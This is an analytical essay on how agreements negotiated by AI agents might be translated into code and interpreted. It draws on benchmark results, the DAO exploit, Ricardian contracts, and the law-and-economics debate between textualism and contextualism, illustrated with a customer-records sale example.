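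### How often models translate correctly

Squares and chip colours fit easily into a form with fixed slots, but most agreements don't, and how well a model translates them depends on how explicit the text already is. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports a system that turns software requirements into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "a reply eventually follows every request". Its output matched the reference formula exactly for 94.5% to 96.7% of the sentences in three collections. Those sentences are short and regular, with placeholders instead of real content. The parser that Sajja and Zimmermann used made no errors on final agreements, which were similarly explicit.

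Accuracy is much lower when the text leaves more to work out. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a computer system may behave, and graded the results by running them. The strongest model was correct 16% of the time, or 26% when it also received the names that the specification had to use. Open models were correct at most 1% of the time. Every model wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+, so a specification that runs without errors may still describe the wrong system.

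*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) tested 24 models on "contracts" in the programmer's sense, which state what must be true before and after a program runs. The five best models were all proprietary, and the best open ones got 47% right on the first attempt. Some wrong answers looked correct and passed the developers' own tests, but automatically generated tests caught them.

These studies are about software, so their figures are only a rough guide to commercial agreements, for which there is less evidence. *SmartEval* (2026) is a benchmark for translating rental, employment and confidentiality agreements into Solidity, the main language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. It gives 35% of the marks for fidelity to the business logic and 10% for code quality, since well-written code can implement the wrong deal. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance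 of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a version of ChatGPT from January 2024 translated four legal statements into logic in a single session. The model used a programming interface that did not exist. The author, who judged the results alone, did not notice three of the failures until writing the paper.

### What the translator decides

Even a good translation involves decisions about meaning. Le and Son (2024), in *An Experiment with LLM in Contract Extraction*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 to translate 11 supply contracts into clauses that each name a party, a duty and a deadline. Most of the clauses matched the ones the researchers expected. In one contract, a lumber yard promises 144,000 board feet of lumber "at or above Number 2 Common grade", in 14 to 16 trailer loads within one month. The translation changes "one month" to "by week 4", which in most months ends two or three days early.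 It drops "or above" from the grade, so it is no longer clear that the yard may send better wood. It also omits the trailer loads and requires the buyer to pay by week 4, although the original contract set no payment date.

The payment date also appears in Le and Son's own hand-written version, so it was not a model error. Their formal language requires a time in every clause, which forces whoever writes a clause to choose one even where the contract has a gap. This requirement added a term that the parties had never discussed.

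Le and Son also tried an automated check, in which a model reasoned step by step about whether each clause matched the contract. The model approved almost everything, including clauses they had deliberately made wrong. It did better on simple facts such as the names of the parties.

Chivers and Curran (2024), in *Ambiguity is the last thing you need*, argue that writing contracts in a programming language would leave no room for different readings. Using the platform of Jylo, Curran's employer, they had GPT-4 read court judgments and rewrite the disputed wording in the general-purpose language C#. One case concerned a lease that set each year's rent by multiplying the previous rent by the current price index and dividing by the index for 2013. The previous rent already includes earlier rises in the index, so the formula counts those rises again every year. If prices rise by 3% a year, a rent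 of 1,000 reaches about 5,080 after ten years, while a rent that kept pace with prices would reach about 1,340.

The court concluded that the parties had meant the rent to keep pace with prices. GPT-4 was given the judgment, but the program it wrote applies the formula as printed. The program has only one meaning and runs without error, but it calculates the rents that the court rejected.

In another case, the parties disagreed about whether a bank's guarantee covered refunds if a shipbuilder became insolvent. GPT-4's code takes two dates and whether the ship was a total loss, and returns a refund of about 28.5 million. It has no input for insolvency. The code therefore assumes that the bank owes something, which was the point in dispute, and calculates how much. Chivers and Curran treat this output as agreeing with the court, which ordered the bank to pay.

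### Approving a rule and understanding it

Having both sides approve a translation can catch mistakes if each side can check it. CT-Bench made checking easy because each player's prompt listed the best route and the chips needed for both sides. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red offered a red chip for the goal square, which is green, and left out a red square that Blue needed. Blue spotted both mistakes before agreeing. The payment contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested are also easy to check, since they set one number for each action.

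But if an agent cannot follow the program, it is approving only its own guess about what the program does. Suppose a model translates the customer-records agreement into a rule that pays the supplier 1,000 credits if `count_duplicates(file)` returns 200 or less. Both agents approve it. The function compares whole rows, but the buyer's agent assumed that it would also match one customer under two spellings. On the supplier's file it returns 40, and the software pays. A function that also matched spellings would have returned 310, and the supplier would have received nothing. The agents still disagree about "duplicate", but the model's choice of function now decides whose meaning applies, and they may not notice the disagreement until the software has paid or refused to pay.

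Testing a rule on examples is a better check than reading it. Before approving, each agent could write a few small test files, such as one with a name in two spellings and one with two people at the same address, and state what the count should be. If the agents' answers differ from each other or from the function's count, they have found a disagreement before signing. This applies the idea behind the multiple-choice questions that Liu and colleagues used, and *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* gives some reason to generate the tests automatically. The check still depends on a test covering the awkward case and each agent answering honestly.

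### What "reasonable" loses when it becomes a number

Some terms lose little meaning when translated into code. If "end of day Friday" becomes 23:59 on Friday in the buyer's time zone, both agents can plan around it. "Reasonable" loses more, because the translator has to pick a number before anyone knows how messy the supplier's data is.

Suppose the translator sets the limit at 200 duplicates. The buyer values a file with 50 duplicates at 1,500 credits and one with 500 at 1,050, so if the value falls evenly in between, a file with 200 is worth 1,350. Suppose also that the raw data turns out to be so messy that cleaning it to 500 duplicates costs the supplier 900, and cleaning it to 200 costs 1,600. Cleaning to 500 would produce a joint gain of 150, while cleaning to 200 would produce a joint loss of 250. The rule pays the supplier only if the file has 200 or fewer duplicates, so unless the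 agents renegotiate, the supplier is better off delivering nothing, and the possible gain is lost.

The limit can also be too loose. Suppose the raw data contains exactly 200 duplicates, and removing 150 of them would cost 50 credits and make the file worth 150 credits more. The supplier can still send the file untouched and collect its 1,000 credits. An interpreter who applied "reasonable" after delivery could avoid both problems.

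A fixed limit also lets a single row decide the whole payment. The supplier earns 1,000 with 200 duplicates and nothing with 201. The easiest way to meet the limit may be to delete a doubtful row that actually describes a separate customer, and this would count as an improvement under a rule that counts only duplicates.

A better formula can recover some of what the limit loses. If the price falls by one credit for each duplicate, the supplier bears the buyer's loss and has reason to clean the file as long as the work is worthwhile. With messy data, it would stop at 500 duplicates rather than spend another 700 credits to save 300. With clean data, it would do the 50 credits of extra work. The agents don't need the word "reasonable" for this, but they must know the buyer's loss per duplicate in advance and agree on how to count duplicates. The formula also leaves out other things that "reasonable"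 might cover, such as how the supplier handled incomplete addresses.

### The DAO

The DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a 2016 investment fund, had a contract that consisted only of code. The fund ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Investors paid in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly 150 million dollars. The fund's website stated that the program set the terms and that no explanation or other document could add to them.

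The program let an investor leave and move their share into a new fund. It sent the ether before reducing the investor's recorded balance. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be a program that runs as soon as the money arrives. On 17 June 2016, someone used a receiving program that immediately requested another withdrawal. Because the recorded balance had not changed, the fund's program paid out the full share again, and the cycle repeated. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund.

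Approval of the program had given the investors little protection. A security firm had reviewed it before the sale, and five days before the attack one of the fund's creators had assured investors that this type of flaw put none of their money at risk.

The blockchain held a complete record of every payment, so nobody disputed what had happened, only what the agreement required. If the program was the whole agreement, the attacker had kept to it. An anonymous letter published the next day, from someone claiming to be the attacker, made this argument and cited the fund's own terms. If the agreement was what investors believed they had bought, each share could be withdrawn only once, and the attacker had taken other people's money.

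On 20 July 2016, most of the Ethereum network adopted a change to the ledger that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept the unaltered ledger running as Ethereum Classic. The term that gave the program precedence over every other document therefore held only as long as the people who could change the ledger accepted it.

### Binding the words to the code

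The Ricardian contract is an older design that keeps the agreement's natural-language text. Ian Grigg developed it in the mid-1990s for Ricardo, a system for trading digital assets such as bonds. Each bond has a single text file, with legal prose that tells the holder what the issuer owes and labelled fields that give the software details such as the number of decimal places. The issuer signs the file digitally. The system then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a character of the file, and every transfer of the bond includes this hash.

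The hash identifies the text the parties agreed to. If two agents keep different summaries of a long negotiation, a hash in each payment would point to one file, so neither agent could later pass off another version as the contract. But the hash does not show that a program does what the prose requires, or clarify what "reasonable" means.

Later designs under the same name also link the prose to code that carries it out. For the customer records, the prose could promise data "deduplicated to a reasonable standard", a field could set the limit at 200 duplicates, and an attached function could count them. The prose and the function can still conflict. If the raw data was very messy, a file with 500 duplicates might be reasonable under the prose but fail the function's test.

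The agents therefore need a term that states whether the code or the prose prevails. If the code prevails, they take the same risk as the DAO's investors. If the prose prevails, the software can act on the code's result at once, and either agent can challenge it later. This works well for payments and delivery times, which a program can check, while the prose governs quality. But a challenge requires an interpreter to read the prose, and the agents would want to know beforehand whether that interpreter will also read their negotiation, which the hash does not cover unless they put it in the file.

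## Text or context in the law and economics of interpretation

Textualists think an interpreter should rely on the written contract and little else. Contextualists think the interpreter should also weigh extrinsic evidence (evidence from outside the contract), such as negotiations, past dealings, trade custom and perhaps, for agents, their prompts. Both camps want to know what each party could reasonably have taken the other to be promising, rather than what a party privately had in mind, but they disagree about how much evidence is needed to determine this.

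*Contract Interpretation Redux* (Schwartz and Scott, 2010) gives the example of a buyer who complains that goods are of the wrong quality. The buyer offers as evidence the goods themselves, the written contract with its specifications, two memoranda that the parties exchanged before signing, and an account of their conversations. A textualist court considers the goods and the contract, while a contextualist court also considers the memoranda and sometimes the conversations.

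Two American cases show how much this choice can matter. In *Mitchill v. Lath* (1928), a woman bought a farm in New York after the sellers orally promised to remove an ugly ice house across the road. The written contract covered the sale in detail but did not mention the ice house. New York's highest court refused to enforce the promise because the document looked complete without it. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Thomas Drayage* (1968), a contractor working for a California power company had agreed to cover any injury to property that its work caused. A metal cover fell and damaged the company's own turbine. The contractor had evidence that the parties meant the clause to cover only other people's property, but the trial judge excluded it because the words seemed plain. The state's supreme court held that a judge must look at credible evidence of what the parties meant before deciding that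 their words are plain.

The ice house case was about which terms the contract contained. Courts decide this under the parol evidence rule, which stops a party from proving an earlier understanding if the parties intended the written document to be complete. Firms often add a merger clause, which states that the document replaces all their earlier discussions. New York courts treat a merger clause as nearly conclusive, while California courts let a party contradict it with other evidence. The turbine case was about what an agreed term meant. On that question, textualist courts apply the plain meaning rule and hear no outside evidence if the words look clear to the judge, so the judge can often decide the case from the documents, without a trial.

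If a judge finds the text ambiguous, textualists and contextualists mostly do the same thing. Textualist courts then hear outside evidence too, as Judge Friendly did in a dispute over the meaning of "chicken". The two camps therefore disagree mainly about words that look clear to an outsider but that one party claims had another meaning.

### The case for text

Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott set out the best-known economic argument for textualism in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (2003), and the 2010 article restates it in reply to critics. Contextualist judges have often worried about weaker parties. In *Masterson v. Sine* (1968), for example, California's supreme court remarked that the side relying on spoken words is usually the economic underdog. Schwartz and Scott reply that this concern is no reason to impose the same rule on two companies with lawyers. Their argument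 covers only contracts between firms, so it does not apply when a consumer's agent buys from a retailer's agent.

The economic argument starts from the cost of accuracy. Parties could reduce mistakes by writing down every detail, and courts could reduce them by hearing every witness, but a trial lasting years isn't worthwhile for a modest sale. Some mistakes are therefore worth tolerating, and the parties know best how many, since they pay for the drafting and the litigation and know what a correct reading is worth to them. Judges see little of that cost and bear none of it. A judge who is reluctant to make someone pay without near certainty may insist on more evidence than the parties would have chosen to pay for.

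The next step in the argument is that firms are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average result and not how much results vary. A firm that only wants profit is indifferent between an even chance of winning or losing 1 dollar and an even chance of winning or losing 10,000 dollars. Most people would prefer the smaller bet, because losing 10,000 dollars would hurt them more than winning it would help.

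Schwartz and Scott argue that a court reading only the text will be right on average. Firms know which evidence the court will see, so they add detail to the contract until the court's most likely reading is the correct one. Commercial judges also don't systematically favor buyers or sellers, so they should err in each direction equally often. More evidence would make the errors smaller but would not change the average.

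Suppose a correct reading of "reasonable" in the customer-records sale allows 200 duplicates. An interpreter with only the text might allow 150 in some disputes and 250 in others, while one who also read the negotiations might allow 190 or 210. A supplier that makes hundreds of such sales gains about as much from the high readings as it loses from the low ones, so it has no reason to pay for the narrower range, and neither does a buyer that makes hundreds of purchases.

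Extra evidence can also help a party that wants to escape a bad deal. Schwartz and Scott imagine a contract for "a minimum of 2000 units" and a buyer who later claims that the industry treats a minimum as an estimate. The claim may be true, but if prices have fallen, the buyer has reason to make it even if it is false. Parties who want a technical meaning need only define it if courts assume ordinary English, but if courts are open to any private meaning, parties who want ordinary English have to rule out every private meaning that someone might later invent.

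Schwartz and Scott conclude that textualism should be the default, the rule that applies unless the parties choose another. They consider the parties' right to choose the more important half of their claim, and complain that critics mostly ignore it. Parties in New York can have a court consider a memorandum by attaching it to the contract, but those in California cannot be sure that a court will ignore their negotiations, even if they include a merger clause.

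Courts have reason to look beyond a merger clause, because a party may never have agreed to it. In *International Milling v. Hachmeister* (1955), a Pennsylvania court admitted evidence of negotiations to show that a buyer had not accepted the written contract as complete, even though the contract contained such a clause. Although parties are free to choose an interpretive rule, a court must still decide whether they chose one.

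### Cheating in front of an inaccurate court

James Bowers raised an objection that Schwartz and Scott call significant. If courts often misread contracts, a party can deliver less than it promised and hope that a court will err in its favour. It might therefore not be enough for courts to be right on average, because the chance of an error would change how parties perform.

Schwartz and Scott answer with an example. A seller agrees to build a structure for 100. The structure costs 80 to build and is worth 120 to the buyer, so each side gains 20. The court reads the contract correctly with probability 0.55. It reads the contract as requiring a worse structure with probability 0.225, and a better one with the same probability. The seller can cheat by building the worse structure for 40. If the court finds a breach, the seller sells the structure elsewhere for what it cost and pays the buyer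 damages of 20.

| What the court decides the contract required | Probability | Seller's result if it complies | Seller's result if it cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse structure | 0.225 | 20 | 60 |
| The structure the parties agreed on | 0.55 | 20 | −20 |
| A better structure | 0.225 | −20 | −20 |
| Average | | 11 | −2 |

The seller does better by 13 if it complies, even though the court is wrong almost half the time. A seller that cheats gains only if the court errs on the low side, and loses if the court is right or errs on the high side.

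Accuracy still affects the size of the incentive. With a court that was always right, complying would earn 20 and cheating would lose 20, a difference of 40. The example also assumes that the buyer takes every bad delivery to court. If the buyer instead contests only 60% of bad deliveries and never contests a good one, complying still earns 20, but cheating earns 60 when uncontested and an average of −2 when contested, or 22.8 overall, so the seller does better by cheating. With a perfectly accurate court, cheating would earn only 12, and the seller would comply. Buyers are likely to let bad deliveries pass in small sales, where a dispute costs more than it recovers, and many sales between agents will be small.

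The example also depends on the court not lowering its view of what the contract requires after seeing a poor structure. Schwartz and Scott defend this by arguing that a sensible court would not treat the poor structure as evidence of what the parties intended, since otherwise sellers could change the meaning of their contracts by performing badly.

### Replies from the critics

Several critics doubt that firms are risk-neutral. Schwartz and Scott accept that a firm may want all the evidence heard if the contract is important enough, such as one it will reuse many times. In their 2003 article, they explain why a firm might also fear a single loss. If the loss leaves it unable to pay rent or interest, the disruption adds to the damage, and the firm acts as if it were risk-averse. They think few contracts are so important. This is plausible for a large company whose agents buy thousands of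 data files a year, but less so for a small business that buys one file and builds a product on it.

Shawn Bayern questions the claim that courts are right on average. If we know only that a court will pick some number from −3 to 3, he argues, we have no more reason to expect its errors to center on zero than on two. Schwartz and Scott reply that this assumes the court picks at random, and that firms would not pay to write detailed contracts for such a court. In their view, firms include detail because it makes the correct reading more likely than the alternatives.

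The reply works only if the drafters notice which words need more detail, and the agents that Huang and colleagues tested seldom asked about unclear limits.

Bayern also objects to treating interpretations as points on a scale. Schwartz and Scott themselves mention a seller who owns four Ming vases and promises to sell "one Ming vase", and the four vases can't be averaged. Schwartz and Scott could instead compare readings by their monetary value to the parties, which can be averaged. But the errors would then have to balance in monetary terms, and a judge's impartiality is not enough to ensure that.

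In the customer-records sale, suppose that the supplier delivers a file with 180 duplicates, and that each duplicate above 50 costs the buyer one credit. If the contract allowed 50 duplicates but the interpreter allows 500, the buyer loses 130 credits. If the contract allowed 500 but the interpreter allows only 50, the supplier may lose its whole price of 1,000 credits. Even if the two errors are equally likely, the supplier's expected loss could be far larger. Schwartz and Scott accept that errors can hurt one party more than the other, but respond that firms usually write contracts that even out the losses. The price formula that charges the supplier one credit per duplicate would do this, because a small error in the count would change the payment only slightly.

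Bayern also argues that contextualism might lead to fewer trials. Most disputes end without a trial, and rational parties should settle about as often under either rule. Trials happen when someone is too optimistic about winning, and more evidence leaves less room for optimism because it makes the result easier to predict. Schwartz and Scott reply that neither side has modelled irrationally optimistic firms, and that they assume firms pursue profit rationally. But if firms were all rational and equally well informed, few disputes would reach trial under either rule, and textualism would save little by avoiding trials. Their cost argument therefore needs some other reason for trials, such as one party knowing something that the other does not.

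### Whether text can do without context

The oldest objection to textualism is that words have no meaning without context. Schwartz and Scott agree that words need context, and they reject contracts scholar Steven Burton's charge that they want judges to read with only a dictionary. Even a textualist judge reads the whole contract, sees what the parties delivered, hears each side's account of the dispute and knows something about the world. If a contractor agrees to build "a structure" of certain dimensions for a chemical company, the judge can work out that a garden gazebo is unsuitable for storing chemicals.

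But the company might have wanted a gazebo for its front lawn. Schwartz and Scott answer that the parties can put the context into the contract by opening it with a statement of what the structure is for, defining unusual words and attaching specifications. The first few additions help a court a great deal and later ones help less, but each makes the contract longer and harder to write. Firms should therefore stop before they have described everything, and the court will have to interpret what they left unclear.

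This answer is weakest where the parties share a meaning so familiar that they don't think to write it down. In the Oregon case *Hurst v. W.J. Lake* (1932), a contract for horse-meat scraps gave the buyer a discount on any scraps with less than 50% protein. Some of the scraps fell just short, and the buyer took the discount. The seller argued that in this trade 49.5% or more counted as 50%. The term "50%" looks plain to an outsider, but the court allowed evidence of the trade's practice.

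The case also shows that opportunism can work in the other direction, because a buyer who knows the trade's practice can insist on the literal number to get a lower price. Juliet Kostritsky has argued against one default rule for all contracts because a literal reading sometimes prevents opportunism and sometimes rewards it.

With Peter Gerhart, she proposes a method they call efficient contextualism, which they illustrate with *Hurst* and other cases. The interpreter first identifies the facts that would decide which reading gives the parties the larger joint gain, then asks whether the parties' conflicting claims about those facts justify a trial. Context therefore guides the interpretation from the start, but the judge doesn't automatically hear every witness. In *Hurst*, a tolerance of half a percentage point might make sense if protein tests are imprecise, and a judge could ask for evidence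 on that point alone.

For agents, the method is attractive because it directs an interpreter to a few useful facts. But the interpreter must know a good deal about the business to identify the larger joint gain. In the customer-records sale, the interpreter would need reliable figures for the supplier's costs and the buyer's use of the data, and each side would have reason to misstate its own figure.

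Burton suggests a compromise in which courts consider trade custom and past dealings but ignore the negotiations, which he regards as too subjective. Schwartz and Scott think this gives up the advantages of both methods, because the court saves little money if it still has to hold a hearing on custom, and it excludes some of the most informative evidence. Their criticism is weaker if evidence of negotiations is less trustworthy than evidence of custom. A firm can choose what it says in a negotiation with a later dispute in mind, but it can't control the customs of its trade on its own.

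### Posner's formula

Posner (2004), in *The Law and Economics of Contract Interpretation*, adds the cost of writing a contract to the expected cost of a dispute over it:

*C* = *x* + *p*(*x*) × [*y* + *z* + *e*(*x*, *y*, *z*)]

Here *x* is the cost of negotiating and drafting, *p* is the probability of a dispute that reaches court, *y* is what the parties spend on litigation, *z* is what the dispute costs the court, and *e* is the cost of mistakes. Careful drafting changes the chance of a dispute, so *p* depends on *x*. Errors depend on the effort that goes into drafting and litigation, so *e* depends on *x*, *y* and *z*. The best method of interpretation is the one with the lowest total cost.

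The calculation below uses invented numbers for the customer-records sale. Drafting costs 20 credits, and the chance of a dispute is 0.1. The process row adds the parties' costs to the court's. A mistaken ruling costs 450 credits, the difference in value to the buyer between a strict file and a loose one.

| | Text only | Text and context |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 20 | 20 |
| Process, if there is a dispute | 100 | 200 |
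| Chance of a mistaken ruling | 30% | 10% |
| Expected cost of mistakes | 135 | 45 |
| Total cost of a dispute | 235 | 245 |
| Total cost of the contract | 43.5 | 44.5 |

Interpreting the text alone costs one credit less in total, although the interpreter makes three times as many mistakes. Considering context costs 100 credits more per dispute and prevents a mistake in one dispute out of five, so it is worth doing only if a mistake costs more than 500 credits. In a sale where a mistake cost 600 credits, the total cost would be 48 credits with text alone and 46 with context.

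The figure of 450 overstates the joint loss. The supplier saves 300 by delivering the loose file, so the two agents together lose only 150. With that number, text costs 34.5 and context 41.5. Schwartz and Scott's argument reduces the estimated loss further. If a mistaken ruling only moves money from one firm to another, and the errors balance over many contracts, then *e* is close to zero and the cheaper process is always better. Mistakes are then costly only because people expect them and change their behavior, for example when a supplier delivers a loose file because it hopes to win the dispute.

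The case for text depends heavily on the 100-credit cost of the extra process. For human firms, that money pays for lawyers to search old correspondence and question witnesses. Software can keep a full record of an agent's negotiation, and a judge model can read it in seconds. If reading it added only 1 credit to the cost of a dispute and still cut mistakes to 10%, the total with context would be 34.6, against 43.5 for text alone. However, the record's reliability would depend on who kept it and on whether either agent had written parts of it to influence a later reader.

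With a one-in-ten chance of a dispute, an extra credit of drafting must save ten credits per dispute to pay for itself. In the text-only case, spending 5 more credits on drafting the customer-records contract would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a mistake from 30% to below about 19%, or the chance of a dispute from 10% to below about 8%. This limits how much parties will spend on drafting for a court that reads only text.

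When the text doesn't settle a point, Posner thinks the most economical course is often for the judge to use commercial common sense and ask what the parties would probably have agreed on, which is cheaper than hearing evidence. If this cut mistakes from 30% to 20% and cost no more than reading the text, the total in the example would be 39, lower than either method in the table. The saving depends on the interpreter having good sense about the trade. Posner stresses that the right doctrine depends on who applies it, so judges, juries and arbitrators may each need different rules. In Cohen's survey, the choice of method similarly depends on drafting costs, the risk of opportunism and how likely courts are to err.

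### Traders who deal repeatedly

Lisa Bernstein studied how merchants interpret contracts when they run their own courts. *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996) examined the arbitration system of the National Grain and Feed Association, whose members trade crops and animal feed, and a 2001 article examined the cotton industry. She found that the arbitrators applied the written terms strictly, although as members of the trade they were better placed than judges to weigh its customs.

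Her explanation is that merchants follow different rules while a relationship is working than after it has failed. A buyer may accept a late delivery from a good supplier because it wants to keep trading and expects the supplier to return the favour, but neither wants the favour to become a legal duty. If a tribunal treated past patience as evidence of what the contract meant, buyers would have reason to be less patient. Agents could face the same problem. If a buyer's agent twice accepts a file with 300 duplicates, an interpreter might later treat 300 as the agreed meaning of "reasonable".

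Schwartz and Scott cite this work as evidence that firms prefer textualism. However, the merchants had support that most contracting parties lack. A member who behaved badly risked its reputation in a small trade, so the merchants did not have to rely on the contract alone. The arbitrators were also grain merchants who knew the trade's vocabulary, so even their text-only rulings drew on a lot of context that nobody had to present as evidence. An interpreter from outside the trade would lack that knowledge.

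Ronald Gilson, Charles Sabel and Schwartz's coauthor Robert Scott use differences like this to take a middle position. They argue that textualists and contextualists each have a particular kind of contract in mind, and that the right method depends on uncertainty, meaning how hard it is to foresee what will happen during the contract, and scale, meaning how many other parties make similar deals.

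If uncertainty is low, two firms can write down what they want in advance and have good reason to ask a court to follow the text. If many firms make similar deals, they can also share the cost of developing standard terms, as the grain merchants did, and each new contract can use terms whose meaning others have already worked out. If uncertainty is high, for example because two companies are developing a new product, they can't write precise terms at the start. They often agree instead on how to share information and make decisions as they learn more, and an interpreter has to understand that process to judge whether one of them abused it.

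On this view, the best way to interpret an agreement to sell 10,000 customer records could change as the market matures. In a new market, with few similar deals and little agreement about what "deduplicated" means, the negotiation may be the best available evidence of its meaning. After thousands of sales, an industry body could publish a definition that every agent can cite, and a text-only reading would become both cheap and accurate. But someone has to write that definition, and each firm would prefer that another firm pay for it.

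### Evidence from contracts and courts

Schwartz and Scott describe the evidence for their theory as sketchy. Part of it comes from contracts themselves, where merger clauses are very common. Some contracts go further, such as a 2002 alliance agreement between DuPont and the packaging company EarthShell, which says that the parties' duties come from its "precise and literal language". Such clauses show that some sophisticated parties want textualism. A merger clause is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it mainly serves to exclude additional terms. A firm could want to exclude an oral promise about an ice house and still want a court to consider what "50%" means in its trade.

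Firms also choose which state's law will govern their contracts. Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller examined 2,865 contracts of publicly held companies. The parties chose New York law in 46% of them, Delaware law in about 15%, and California law in fewer than 8%, although California was second only to New York as the parties' place of business. Miller attributes the difference between New York and California largely to New York's strict enforcement of written bargains.

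Firms may have other reasons to choose New York law, such as its predictability and experience, and simply accept its approach to interpretation. New York is the centre of American finance, so its law is familiar to the lawyers and lenders in many large deals. Since 1984, a state statute has also allowed parties to contracts worth at least 250,000 dollars to choose New York law even if the deal has no connection to the state. The contracts of public companies are also weak evidence of what small firms prefer.

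The number of states on each side is uncertain too. In a survey of court decisions completed in October 2009, Scott counted 38 textualist states and nine contextualist ones, and could not classify the rest. Schwartz and Scott use this to show that most American courts reject the approach most scholars favour. But they cite the survey as a document in their own files, so readers cannot check how Scott handled doubtful states.

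Labeling each state textualist or contextualist also hides differences within the state. Contracts for the sale of goods fall under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law whose sales provisions every state except Louisiana has adopted, and which expressly rejects the plain meaning rule. New York is therefore textualist for a construction contract and much less so for a shipment of chicken. A sale of data could be treated either way, depending on whether the court regards the data as goods. Even California's position is open to argument. In *Yes, Judge Kozinski, There Is a Parol Evidence Rule in California*, a 1995 study of the state's cases, Susan Martin-Davidson concluded that this was among the most confused areas of California law.

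Joshua Silverstein used the West Key Number System, a legal publisher's index that sorts the points decided in court cases into numbered topics, to test the claim that textualism reduces litigation. *Using the West Key Number System* (Silverstein 2016) compared the amount of litigation over interpretation under textualism and contextualism in fourteen ways. Thirteen comparisons showed no statistically significant difference, and the other showed more litigation under textualism, the opposite of what Schwartz and Scott's theory predicts. A larger study, *Contract Interpretation Enforcement Costs* (Silverstein 2019), found no significant difference on any of twelve measures. Silverstein concluded that the data supported neither the textualists' claim that contextualism costs more to enforce nor the contextualists' claim that textualism does.

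This is the most direct test of the cost argument, and it counts against a confident version of it, but it covers only part of Posner's formula. Measures of how much litigation occurs correspond most closely to *p*, the chance of a dispute. They are poor measures of how much each case costs, how often the courts are right, or how much firms spend on drafting because they expect a strict reader. Even if textualism and contextualism led to equally many disputes, textualism could save money by ending them without a trial, or contextualism could produce better rulings.

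Silverstein himself warns that the confusion in the case law makes this kind of research difficult. The uncertainty about how to classify states affects his result as well as Scott's count. If a study puts some contextualist states in the textualist group, or the reverse, any real difference between the two methods looks smaller. A study could therefore find no significant difference either because the method of interpretation has no effect on litigation or because it has a moderate effect and some states were misclassified.

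## What counts as context when the negotiators are language models

Textualists and contextualists developed their positions for contracts between people, who keep letters and can testify about what they understood. Agents leave far more text, but an agent has no memory of a negotiation beyond the records someone gives it. Someone looking beyond the contract to interpret the customer-records sale might have the agents' messages, each principal's instructions, the reasoning each model wrote before replying, and logs of earlier sales. The table shows who holds each record, whether the other side could have seen it, and how a party could tamper with it.

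| Evidence | Who holds it | Visible to the other side before signing? | How a party could alter or manufacture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | Both sides | Yes | Produce a different version later |
| Message log | Both sides, sometimes a platform | Yes | Edit its own copy, or plant useful statements during the negotiation |
| System prompt and principal's instructions | The principal | No | Rewrite them after a dispute begins, or write them for a later reader |
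| Reasoning traces | The principal or the model's provider | No | Tell the agent what to write, or keep only the helpful traces |
| Model and version | The principal and the provider | Only if the principal discloses it | Name another version, or rerun the model until the answer suits |
| Past dealings | Both principals, though perhaps not their agents | Yes | Make cheap deals that create a useful pattern |

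### Records that both sides saw

The final text is the safest evidence, because both agents had it when they agreed, but there may not be a single final text. Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, and the contracts scholar David Hoffman give an example in *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming* (April 2026). When a deal negotiated by two agents goes wrong, the parties have the published terms, the negotiated changes, the agents' logs and the platform's configuration. Hoffman points out in *Agentic...Zombies?* that nobody has a standard answer to which of these is the agreement. In the customer-records sale, the supplier's published terms might define a duplicate as an identical row, while the agents' messages promise "no repeated customers". The interpreter would have to choose between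 the terms and the messages before interpreting either.

A party can also fake a document. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast episode *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, McCormack said she worries more about faked documents than faked video, because almost every dispute depends on some document.

Each side has its own copy of the message log. If one side edits its copy, the two will no longer match, but the mismatch won't show who made the edit. Software can fix this by signing each message and including a hash of the previous one, so that any later change breaks the chain of hashes. *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)*, an expired proposal for an internet standard, combines such chains with outside timestamps and a check meant to catch selective logging.

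None of this detects a statement that a party planted during the negotiation. Suppose the supplier's agent writes in message 212 of 300, "As usual, we count only identical rows", and the buyer's agent, busy with the price, doesn't reply. The message is genuine and the buyer's agent received it, so a later interpreter might treat the lack of a reply as agreement. People plant statements in letters too, but writing letters takes work, and an agent can bury one sentence in hundreds of messages with almost no effort. An interpreter could therefore give little weight to statements that the other side never answered.

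### Prompts and instructions

A system prompt contains a model's standing instructions, including whom it works for and how to behave. In the catalogue example, the buyer's prompt is the best evidence of what the buyer wanted, but the supplier never saw it. If a contract means what each party could reasonably have understood the other to be promising, a principal can't use its own hidden prompt to settle the meaning in its favour.

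Prompts can still help by showing what each party meant. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, provides that if both parties gave a term the same meaning, that meaning governs. If their meanings differed, and one party knew or had reason to know the other's meaning, the other party's meaning governs as long as that party was unaware of any difference. Both prompts might set the limit at 200 duplicates, which would settle the meaning of "reasonable" even though neither side saw the other's prompt. If the buyer told its agent in the prompt to accept up to 500, the buyer can hardly insist on 50. If the supplier wrote in its prompt that this buyer wanted one row per household and told the agent not to mention it, the buyer's meaning should prevail. In the original example, though, neither side knew what the other meant. The prompts would show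 that the parties misunderstood each other, as in the case of the two ships named Peerless, but would not settle whose meaning governs.

A prompt is usually a text file that the principal controls, so its value as context depends on a record from the time of signing. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user sign an "intent mandate" that allows an agent to buy within limits, such as a spending cap, a merchant category and a validity period. According to Legal Context Protocol's *AP2*, such mandates can pair these limits with the user's intent in ordinary words. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises payment providers and merchants to record what the user reviewed and authorised, and when, and to specify how much discretion the agent has over conditions the user did not mention. An unclear contract term is often such a condition, so the record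 might show only that the principal left the matter to the agent.

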